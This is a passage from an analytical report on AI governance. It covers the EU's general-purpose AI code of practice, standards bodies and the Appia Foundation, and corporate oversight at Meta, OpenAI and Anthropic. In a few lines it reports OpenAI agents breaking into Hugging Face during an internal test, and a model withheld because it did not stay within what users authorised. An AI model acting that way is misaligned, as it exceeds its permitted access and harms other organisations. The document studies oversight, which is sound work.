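The second draft, published on 19 December, divided the risks into two tiers and placed fundamental rights in the lower one, "additional risks for consideration" (Torchio and Goodger, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, 2025). On 11 March 2025 the chairs weakened this further by changing the lower tier to risks "for potential consideration". A provider would have to select such a risk for assessment only if it was specific to the model's "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match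 or exceed those of the most advanced models.

The chairs argued that other laws, such as the EU's rules on data protection and online platforms, dealt with these risks better. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, disputed this in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It noted, for example, that the rules on assessing platforms' risks apply only to companies that run services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They might not cover a developer that sold its model to other businesses.

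The two sides also interpreted the AI Act differently. The chairs emphasised that the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, while CDT emphasised that the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. CDT also argued that some of these harms would pass the chairs' own test. It cited research finding that larger models processed African-American English better but were more biased against its speakers. If this is right, some discrimination gets worse as models become more capable, which is a stronger reply than saying that rights are important.

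Seven MEPs who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to the Commission objecting that assessing these risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Civil society participants sent a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which also objected to the downgrading of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

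The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly addressed the critics' objections. Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET). To do so, a provider lists the risks its model might pose, analyses them, and decides which are systemic (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

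The final version still distinguishes between systemic risks, since a provider can't leave out any of the four named risks but can conclude after analysis that its model poses no systemic risk to fundamental rights. Torchio and Goodger welcome this version because they read it as no longer making that distinction, which is too generous a reading. The outcome was therefore better for civil society than the March 2025 draft but worse than the November 2024 draft, which had discrimination on the main list. The critics had published their demands before the chairs changed the text, so the chairs probably adopted some of them. The MEPs' letter may have influenced the chairs more than the campaigners' letter, because the chairs were interpreting a law those MEPs had helped to write.

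### What the developers got

Companies wanted fewer and looser rules. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, said the second draft risked creating "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Meta called the same draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

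One of the stricter proposals was to have outsiders assess advanced models. In March 2025 the chairs strengthened this requirement while weakening the one on fundamental rights. Providers would need an independent assessment before releasing a model and further ones afterwards. CDT welcomed the change but noted that assessors would have to examine only the risks the provider had identified, so they would not have to look for discrimination if the provider had left it out.

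The final code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, and providers must give evaluators free access to the most capable versions of a model. But providers may skip the outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Torchio and Goodger think outside evaluation could still become normal, because companies want each release to be different from the last. However, a company could advertise a model as faster or better at writing and still claim it was no more dangerous. The exemption could prevent a lot of unnecessary testing if the AI Office checks such claims, but without those checks, providers could use it to avoid most outside evaluations.

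Other changes also favoured developers. Torchio and Goodger report that the chairs removed protections for whistleblowers and the requirement for adequacy assessments. Providers have to submit a full report on a model only when they release it. Torchio and Goodger want interim reports earlier, so that regulators do not discover a danger too late. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which suggests that waiting for a release can be a mistake. But Torchio and Goodger overstate the problem when they say the code contains no safeguards during development, because signatories promise to assess risks continuously throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at set points, and to act on the results.

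Whistleblower protections may have been removed partly for legal reasons, and not only as a concession to industry. The chairs said they had faced "challenging legal constraints", and in a closing statement, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the AI Office to set up its own channel for whistleblowers. They also repeated their narrow reading of systemic risk when they no longer needed to persuade companies to accept a draft, which makes it more likely that they believed the legal argument that had hurt civil society in March.

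### Complaints about unequal access

In a report on the drafting published on 30 April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The US government's mission to the EU had also written to the Commission to object to the code.

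The provider workshops are good evidence that access was unequal, but weaker evidence that access decided the outcome. A developer can legitimately tell the chairs in private that a proposed test is impossible to run, and without that information the drafters might write a bad rule. But developers could also argue against rules they merely disliked, with no campaigners there to answer them. The Commission had promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants, which would let others respond, though only after the discussion was over. In March the chairs also planned to invite civil society groups and businesses that build on the models to discuss the latest draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

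The Commission had planned to publish the code on 2 May but postponed it amid criticism and heavy lobbying. The process seems to have become less open in the following weeks. Torchio and Goodger report that members of the working groups complained of a distinct lack of transparency from about the time of the March draft. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access near the end. This access was potentially a greater advantage than the workshops, because other participants had no further draft to comment on.

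Another complaint was that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took this complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, 2025). They claimed that the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen presented the final text as "co-designed by AI stakeholders", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. The chairs said they had used feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and had needed to make difficult trade-offs. Both statements are accurate but omit who met the drafters in the last weeks. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS considered the code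 a significant step forward but objected to "the closed-doors process conducted with industry".

### Reporters Without Borders and the rightsholders

Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, announced on 2 April 2025, about three weeks after the March draft, that it was leaving the process. It complained that the code did not protect the right to information and that the technology industry had "overwhelming influence" (Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*). The resignation does not seem to have won a new safeguard. The final code requires providers to assess harmful manipulation, which covers some disinformation, but the first draft had already included manipulation. The loss of one participant out of nearly 1,000 also did less damage to the Commission than Axon suffered when it lost nine of its twelve advisers.

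Copyright holders had no vote on the code, so they could criticise the text but not block it. The European Alliance of News Agencies (EANA) warned that the March draft weakened their protection. It objected in particular to relying on robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated programs which pages to avoid. News agencies sell their articles to other publishers, and an agency's robots.txt file can't protect the copies on those publishers' sites. The European Federation of Journalists complained in a published letter that one draft ignored rightsholders' comments and seemed to go backwards.

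Torchio and Goodger report that rightsholders still saw significant compromises in the final code. The code contains five copyright measures, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), one of which requires providers to respect rightsholders' opt-outs when collecting data from the web. But Torchio and Goodger object that the restrictions essentially cover only web crawling, while companies can also train models on what users post on their platforms.

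### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were on the first list of signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. No large Chinese developers were on the list.

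The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many companies have promised to manage the most serious risks, because the safety chapter is meant only for providers of the most advanced models. The chairs wrote it assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have such duties. Cohere signed the code, and its chief executive later attacked the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI as a cartel. The signature suggests that he does not object to common rules as such.

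Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. It considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and will have to show some other way that it meets its legal duties in those two areas.

Meta refused to sign the code at all. It had attacked the second draft months earlier, and the later concessions did not win it over. In September 2026 it did sign the White House accord, which is not legally binding.

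### Why a voluntary code has force

Meta still has to obey the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

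A company that refuses to sign must therefore still comply with the law, but it does not have to demonstrate compliance in the way the code sets out. Signatories get more legal certainty, and *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The AI Office also promised them a one-year grace period for models released after 2 August 2025. But signatories are not immune, because the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

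The legal backstop also leads companies to accept a stricter code, and the more likely they think the Commission is to act, the stricter the code they will accept. In the earlier face recognition example, a company whose ideal was 3 on a ten-point scale of strictness accepted anything up to 5, because practice would stay at 1 if the talks failed. If the company instead expects the Commission to impose rules at 8 when talks fail, it will accept any code up to 8, because rejecting the code would bring rules at least as strict. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the Commission will act, and that practice will otherwise stay at 1, it will accept up to 6.5.

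This may help explain why companies and the US government tried to influence the Commission as well as the chairs. In late May 2025 a press report alleged that the Commission was considering pausing the AI Act's implementation. According to Torchio and Goodger, it later emerged that the Commission had considered a pause only if problems arose with technical standards. But even a mistaken report could have encouraged companies to hold out for a weaker code in the last weeks of drafting.

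A law doesn't always help the campaigners. If the Commission were expected to impose rules with a strictness of only 2, the company would reject anything stricter than 4, and the campaigners would do worse than with no backstop. The law also lets companies argue against strict proposals on the grounds that a code explaining legal duties should not create new ones. Some experts thought the final code went too far beyond what the Act requires.

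### The code in use

The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories have since set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Much of the code's effect will depend on how the taskforce interprets phrases such as "similarly safe". The Commission's description of the taskforce includes no role for the civil society groups that took part in the drafting. The Commission must review the code by 2027, and Witness had asked it to involve these groups in updating the code.

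Each signatory that develops the most advanced models must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework. In it, the company must explain whether outsiders such as governments influence its decisions to develop or release a model, and through what process. A company could answer that outsiders have no influence. But if it claimed to have a process for taking outside advice, the AI Office could compare that claim with the company's conduct. The public could not make that comparison when OpenAI's well-being council objected to erotic chats.

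The AI Office needs enough experts to read these documents critically. The chairs asked the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to pay technical staff much more than usual. They also warned that hundreds of models might exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, which would leave fewer staff for each model unless the Commission raised the threshold. Torchio and Goodger compare the AI Office with Britain's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees in 2025. The chairs also cited the institute as a model for recruiting, and noted that it has no regulation to enforce.

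The AI Act also created two permanent sources of outside advice. One is an advisory forum, whose members the Commission appoints from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat. The forum can write opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them, and it must publish an annual report. Like the 2018 expert group's advice, the forum's is not binding, but the law now guarantees the forum's existence, so the Commission can't simply dissolve it.

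The Act's scientific panel has more influence over enforcement. Its members must be independent of AI providers, and they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then use its powers to investigate the model. If the panel needs information from a provider for its work, it can ask the Commission to obtain it. The panel cannot give companies orders, and the Commission could ignore an alert, but a company that ignored the panel's warning would risk an investigation by the Commission, which can take its model off the market.

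## Who writes technical AI standards

Developers can rely on the EU's code of practice only until European technical standards cover the same duties. A technical standard describes how to build, test or manage something, precisely enough for different people to do it the same way. The main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts. Outside experts write the standards, and employers pay for many of these experts' time.

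### From proposal to publication

ISO (2020) divides the development of a standard into six stages. After someone proposes a standard and the members vote to start work, a working group of experts writes a draft. The parent committee can then comment on it and may ask for further drafts until its members agree on the technical content. National bodies comment and vote at the enquiry stage, and usually vote again on the final text before ISO publishes it.

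Experts write the text of the standards, but each country has one vote on it in the committees that ISO and IEC run jointly, including their committee on AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). A Google engineer can therefore draft a clause without Google having a vote on it. National bodies are supposed to work out their positions at home, taking account of all the interests concerned, and to consider abstaining if they can't agree on one.

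Under the rules, national bodies should also raise problems early. The rules describe major comments first raised at a meeting as "counter-productive", because other delegations have no time to consult at home. This approach is fair to the delegations, but it favours organisations with the resources to follow a draft from the start.

In Europe, national standards bodies stop their own work on a subject once a European standard is under way, according to Small Business Standards' *How are standards drafted*. Anyone with an interest can comment during the enquiry. The national bodies then hold a weighted vote on the final draft and can only approve, disapprove or abstain (ITS Standards' *How we work*). If the standard passes, they must all adopt it unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

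### Agreement without unanimity

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines unanimity as the absence of negative votes. Consensus requires only general agreement, without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and an attempt to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. ISO and IEC use the same definition and add that consensus need not imply unanimity.

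Suppose a consumer expert objects to a draft standard on human oversight because it assumes that someone can watch an AI system for eight hours and stay alert. Her objection is substantial, and if she maintains it from meeting to meeting, it is also sustained. Under the ISO and IEC rules, the committee's leaders then decide whether she speaks for an important part of the interests concerned. If they think she doesn't, they record her objection and carry on. Otherwise, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but she has no veto if they fail. When the leaders are unsure whether a draft has consensus, they can accept a two-thirds vote of the committee's active members as sufficient.

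The definition refers to interests rather than numbers of people, so even a lone consumer expert can argue that consumers are an important part of those interests. But leaders who are behind schedule may be tempted to treat her as one stubborn person.

Countries can block a draft more easily than individual experts can. At the enquiry stage, an ISO draft needs two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's active members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be against it. If 30 active members vote and 22 approve, the draft has more than two-thirds but still fails because the eight votes against are more than a quarter.

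### The committee for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. To support the AI Act, the European Commission asked them in May 2023 for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission wanted the work finished by the end of April 2025.

The Commission asked for "harmonised standards", which CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) defines as European standards adopted at the Commission's request to apply EU legislation. Once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but must then show that the method meets the law. For some biometric systems, a provider can assess its own system only if it has applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must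 use an outside assessor.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025 and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, though consultants may have public clients as well as private ones. National bodies hold the votes, so this doesn't show that companies control them. But CEN allows no technical changes after the final vote, so a national body that dislikes one clause at that stage can only accept or reject the whole standard. The experts who write the early drafts therefore have more influence than the voting rules suggest.

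ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation receive EU funding to take part in standardisation. They can send experts and comment on drafts but, much like the non-voting observer on OpenAI's board, they don't get to decide, because they have no national vote. To win votes, they have to persuade national bodies one at a time, and few consumer groups or unions have an AI specialist in each of the more than thirty countries involved.

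Since July 2023, the EU has also allowed only national bodies from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) to take certain decisions on standards the Commission has requested (CEN-CENELEC, 2023). CEN's full membership also includes the British and Turkish bodies. Under CEN's *Voting policy*, a draft is "pending" if the full membership approves it but the EEA members reject it. The committee then looks for a compromise, and if it finds none, the EEA members decide by weighted vote. This limits the influence of non-EEA national bodies more than that of foreign companies, whose European subsidiaries can still send experts through, for example, the Irish or German body.

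### The cost of taking part and the delays

For most participants, the largest cost is probably time. A specialist who spends one day a week on drafts and meetings for 46 weeks, at a hypothetical €500 a day, costs her employer €23,000 a year, before any travel or fees to a national body. That is a negligible sum for a large developer, but it might be half a salary at a small charity. ISO and IEC ask committees to allow remote participation where possible, which reduces travel costs but not the hours spent reading drafts.

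JTC 21 missed its April 2025 deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups, and a standard could be published after a successful enquiry without a final vote. These measures save months, but skipping the vote removes a chance to object. CEN's guidance recommends keeping the final vote when the enquiry leaves a draft pending.

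The delay also gave the Commission a reason to propose, in November 2025, that the Act's duties for high-risk systems start later. Companies that wanted more time benefited from the slow drafting, although this doesn't mean their experts slowed it down. The committee had to cover ten subjects in two years, and some of those subjects had little settled practice for experts to write down.

### Which standards reach frontier models

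The standards the Commission requested in 2023 cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They do not cover how OpenAI or Google should test a new model for dangerous knowledge of biology. Such testing comes under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, for which companies can use the code of practice.

Standards for high-risk AI systems can still affect frontier developers indirectly. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model has to test the tool for accuracy and bias, and it may need information from the model's developer to do so. If enough customers need the same information, the developer has a commercial reason to provide it.

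ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under it. The standard requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and review how well its procedures work. It sets no limit on a model's capabilities, so two certified developers could reach opposite decisions about releasing the same dangerous model.

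### The Appia Foundation

Companies can also write specifications through their own consortium. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June with 13 initial members. They include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, industrial companies such as Siemens and Ericsson, the testing company Nemko, and Armilla AI, which insures AI systems. Anthropic, Meta and Amazon were not initial members.

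Appia plans to turn the requirements in existing standards and laws into criteria an assessor can check. For example, if a standard requires a company to test its model adequately, an Appia specification might list the records an assessor should examine. The Appia Foundation's *Translating global standards into assessable criteria for the AI value chain* also describes "evidence pass-through". If OpenAI has shown that its model meets a criterion, a hospital supplier that builds on the model can rely on that evidence without repeating the assessment. This could save a lot of work, but if the first assessor missed a flaw, everyone who relied on the result would miss it too.

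Appia may apply more directly to frontier models than JTC 21's high-risk standards do. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says frontier assessments increasingly need to disclose which system was tested, what tools it could use, how assessors drew out its capabilities and how they checked the results. A specification that required these disclosures would make it harder for a developer to advertise a good result from a weak test. But Appia claims no regulatory authority, and meeting its criteria does not by itself establish that a company complies with the law.

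Appia's home page lists three levels of membership but no fees, charter or voting rules. Its host within the Linux Foundation, the Joint Development Foundation, offers new projects ready-made agreements with options to tick. *Preparing a Specification for PAS Submission* (Newberry, 2023) calls this a "standards organization in a box". The Joint Development Foundation's *Membership Agreement* for a small project on patent data shows what such an agreement can contain, though Appia may have chosen different options. That project charges no fees. UXL Foundation, another of the host's projects, develops software for computer chips and lists its membership prices in *Become a Member*.

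| Level | Rights in the patent project | Yearly fee at the UXL Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering member | Can join every working group and sit on the steering committee | $20,000 |
| General member | Can join every working group, but not the steering committee | $5,000 |
| Contributor | Can join the working groups that the steering committee designates, but has no say in decisions that need a three-quarters vote | $0 |

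Large companies could easily pay fees of this size, so the steering committee's powers matter more. In the patent project, the committee decides by consensus where possible, and otherwise by a three-quarters vote of the steering members who have attended at least half of its last four meetings. If Appia used the same rule, and all 13 initial members sat on its committee and attended regularly, a decision would need ten votes, so any four members could block it. The patent project's committee can also expel a member by a three-quarters vote, not counting the member concerned.

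The people affected by AI systems have a weaker position in Appia. Its executive director, Craig Shank, said people whose loans and jobs depend on AI deserve to know that those systems meet criteria "that hold up to scrutiny". Members write the criteria, and Appia has only promised to form an advisory board for academia, government and civil society. It tells prospective members that the coming months' work "will shape AI conformity for years". If the board starts after that, it will be commenting on criteria that companies have already negotiated. According to the Joint Development Foundation, individuals can take part in the host's projects as invited experts, but only organisations can be members.

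Appia's members have different interests, which may protect the public to some extent. An insurer loses money if lax criteria make a dangerous system look safe, and Siemens will want to know about flaws in the models it buys. But their interests will not always match the public's, and neither would necessarily pay to test for harms to people who can't sue them.

Appia's specifications could also become international standards. The Joint Development Foundation can submit a project's specification to ISO and IEC's joint committee on information technology, where national bodies vote on it as a nearly finished draft. SPDX, a format for listing software components, became an international standard this way in 2021. National bodies could reject an Appia specification or ask for changes, but companies would have made most of the early choices.

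### Value questions in technical committees

Critics object that technical committees settle value questions out of public view. The AI Act leaves many such questions to them. For instance, it requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" but does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

Tests for discrimination raise a similar problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women have the qualification the employer asks for. A tool that makes no errors selects those 50 men and 20 women. It passes a test that compares its error rates for men and women, but fails one that requires similar selection rates. Engineers can calculate both results, but they can't calculate which test the tool ought to pass. A committee has to choose one, or let each company choose for itself.

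Committees do make such choices, as the critics say, but their work is only partly secret. CEN reports that anyone can comment on a European draft during the enquiry and that the Commission has permanent access to drafts. But working groups usually meet in private, and the finished standards often cost money. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to several harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. Free access would let people see which test a committee chose, but not who proposed it or which alternatives the experts rejected. Committees could answer much of this criticism by publishing their minutes and replies to comments.

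### Whether companies have the expertise

Companies often know their own models best, especially before release. Their engineers know which tests failed, how much computing power an evaluation needs and whether a proposed safeguard would break the product. A committee without them could easily write a requirement that no company can meet.

But useful expertise also exists outside AI companies. OpenAI itself says that testing by the American and British government institutes led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. These institutes had access to the models, which most outsiders lack. Some of the apparent shortage of outside expertise is therefore a shortage of access, which companies could remedy by letting more outsiders test their models.

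Other parts of a standard need knowledge that AI companies may not have. A nurse knows how often she can check a machine's recommendation during a night shift, and a discrimination lawyer knows what evidence a rejected applicant would need in court. The number of company experts on a committee partly reflects who can pay to attend meetings. OpenAI lists nine standards bodies and industry groups it takes part in, including Appia, and hardly any consumer organisation could staff that many.

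### What a dissenting participant can do

An expert who wants to block a standard needs allies among the national bodies. If she persuades enough of them, the draft may fail or become a Technical Specification, which CEN and CENELEC can publish when a draft lacks enough support or they doubt that it has consensus. This would be a substantial concession because, unlike a harmonised standard, a Technical Specification does not give companies a presumption that they comply with the law. But it would leave companies without a common standard, so a consumer expert who thinks a weak standard is better than none may not press her objection that far.

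A national body can also appeal. ISO/IEC (2004) already provided for separate appeals against the decisions of a subcommittee, a technical committee and the management board. Work on the draft can continue up to the approval stage during an appeal, so appealing doesn't necessarily delay it. In the patent project, by contrast, the chair and the steering committee hear appeals against the committee's own decisions. They must consider an appeal in good faith, but the member can't appeal to a higher body within the project.

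Leaving does little to stop a standard, since the national bodies can still vote for it. A participant who leaves can try to put public pressure on the committee by explaining why. But the patent project's members need approval to publicly disclose information from its meetings, even though the information is not confidential under the charter. If Appia has the same rule, a departing member could criticise the published specifications but might have to keep quiet about the arguments behind them.

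In Europe, a participant who loses in the committee can turn to the EU's institutions. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a harmonised standard does not meet the legal requirements, and the Commission can then refuse to list it, list it with restrictions or withdraw an earlier listing. The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" in some circumstances, for example if the standards are late or do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A consumer group or trade union cannot start a formal objection, but it can take its case to a government or to Members of the European Parliament. It has a better chance if it raised the problem during drafting and can show how the committee responded.

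## Bodies with powers beyond advice

Some bodies have the right to make certain decisions for a company. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. Since the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI with access rights. The value of any of these rights depends largely on who could withdraw it and whether its holder has ever used it against the company's wishes.

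### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on posts unless obeying would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject.

The board used both powers in June 2023, in a case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, who had threatened his opponents with violence in a live-streamed speech. Meta had left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. The board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. The same members made both decisions on the same evidence, so the case shows the effect of a binding power more clearly than most comparisons do. The comparison is still imperfect because suspending a head of government would also have had more serious consequences for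 Meta than deleting one video.

By 2025 the board had made more than 300 recommendations, and by the board's own count Meta had implemented or reported progress on about three-quarters of them. That is a high rate for advice Meta is free to reject, but the figure combines finished changes with work still under way, and it counts a clearer notice to users the same as a new rule on political leaders. The board also cannot veto a policy change. When Meta ended outside fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech in January 2025, the board could only say afterwards that the company had acted hastily.

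Critics objected to the board's narrow powers before it heard its first case. In July 2020, ten advocacy groups urged its five American members in an open letter to demand real authority or resign publicly (Accountable Tech, *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members*, 2020). Facebook, as Meta was then called, had just postponed the board's start to late autumn, and the groups suspected it of sidelining the board until after the presidential election. They also cited Facebook's own civil rights auditors, who had found that the board's remit prevented it from meaningfully reviewing election content.

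None of the five seems to have resigned over the letter. The board began taking cases that October and issued its first rulings in January 2021, after the election. In April 2021, Facebook widened the board's remit to include posts it had decided to leave up. The members might have won this change earlier if they had made it a condition of starting work.

The board has used its decision right to overrule Meta many times. But most rulings concern a single post, and Meta gives up little by obeying them. Meta could also end the arrangement without defying a ruling, by no longer funding the trust that pays for the board.

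### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Holding back a frontier model costs a company far more than deleting a post. OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, after disbanding a team that worked on controlling highly capable future systems. That September, it made the group an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, director of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*, OpenAI's leaders must brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

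There is no public case of the committee delaying a model that management wanted to release. Kolter declined to say in 2025 whether it had ever done so. The obvious candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September 2026 because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. However, the explanation in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* comes from the company's head of safety systems, who does not mention the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the committee "may" oversee decisions about a model's safeguards.

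The committee could still have influenced the decision on Astra, because managers who expect a refusal may never propose the release. But managers who share the committee's concerns might not propose it either, and outsiders can't tell the two cases apart while the committee's proceedings are confidential.

Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, seems to accept that outsiders need better evidence than this. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, quotes him as writing that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A day after his appointment, he said that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He therefore joined as an open critic, and the committee has the power to act on his criticism.

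Three safety researchers also took their concerns to OpenAI's board and safety committees shortly before the company dismissed them. They asked OpenAI to suspend the development of models that would be harder for people to monitor, according to Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*. OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. It said it agreed that models should stay open to monitoring and was investing in this, but it did not promise to suspend development.

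The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, so the Foundation's board could replace the committee's members. Abolishing the committee would be harder, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware made its authority a condition of the restructuring they allowed in 2025. A bigger threat may be pressure on its members once they use their power. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, as they had an undisputed legal right to do, but reinstated him within days after almost all the staff threatened to leave. A committee that blocked a profitable model would need support inside the company, though by the autumn of 2026 it might have found plenty among the researchers.

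### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors through a special share, which carries no right to profits and which they cannot sell. The trust is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. It doesn't rule on individual models. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and would have to elect directors willing to do it.

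The filings for Anthropic's IPO, planned for November 2026, show that the trust's board majority is less secure than it sounds. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust would elect three of the seven directors on its own. Other shareholders would elect another three, and the company's seven founders hold just over half of the votes in those elections. The trust's side would nominate the seventh director, but could not appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

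Suppose the trustees want to delay a new model and the founders want to release it. The trust's three directors vote for the delay, and the three whom the founders effectively chose vote against it. The seventh director then decides. The trust nominated that director, and the founders' committee had the chance to reject the nominee. Each side can therefore keep out the other's favourite candidate, so a conflict over safety would probably depend on the judgement of someone both could accept.

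The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on that committee. She can therefore help decide whether to accept the trust's candidate.

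Public investors will not be able to remove Anthropic's trust. Their shares together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters, against 50.1% for the founders, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. But the blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, but thinks its members look better suited to ordinary good governance than to AI safety.

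The trust has used its power to fill board seats, and its appointees include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined in 2025. It is not known to have removed a director or elected one whom the founders opposed. Political scientist Sarah Kreps, quoted by HeadTopics, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly for the company. Going public makes such a conflict more likely, because Anthropic will have shareholders who bought their shares for the returns.

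### How staff pressure led to embedded evaluators

People can make little use of a decision right if they don't know what the company is doing. In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading developers began to doubt that anyone outside the companies knew enough. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times. Some formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that a letter from employees on "pacing the frontier" drew more than 1,000 supporters.

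On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic, and staff at several companies urged their executives to pause development. Four days later, Amodei published an essay on slowing down, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged the same kind of access at OpenAI.

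The employees probably influenced this a good deal. The best researchers are so scarce that some have been offered hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first to keep them. But the July break-in had also alarmed the public and Congress, and an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's policies to what it saw in its own technology. Moreover, the employees had asked for a pause, which an evaluator can't impose. Letting in six inspectors is a much smaller concession for a company than stopping a training run.

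### What METR may see and publish at Anthropic

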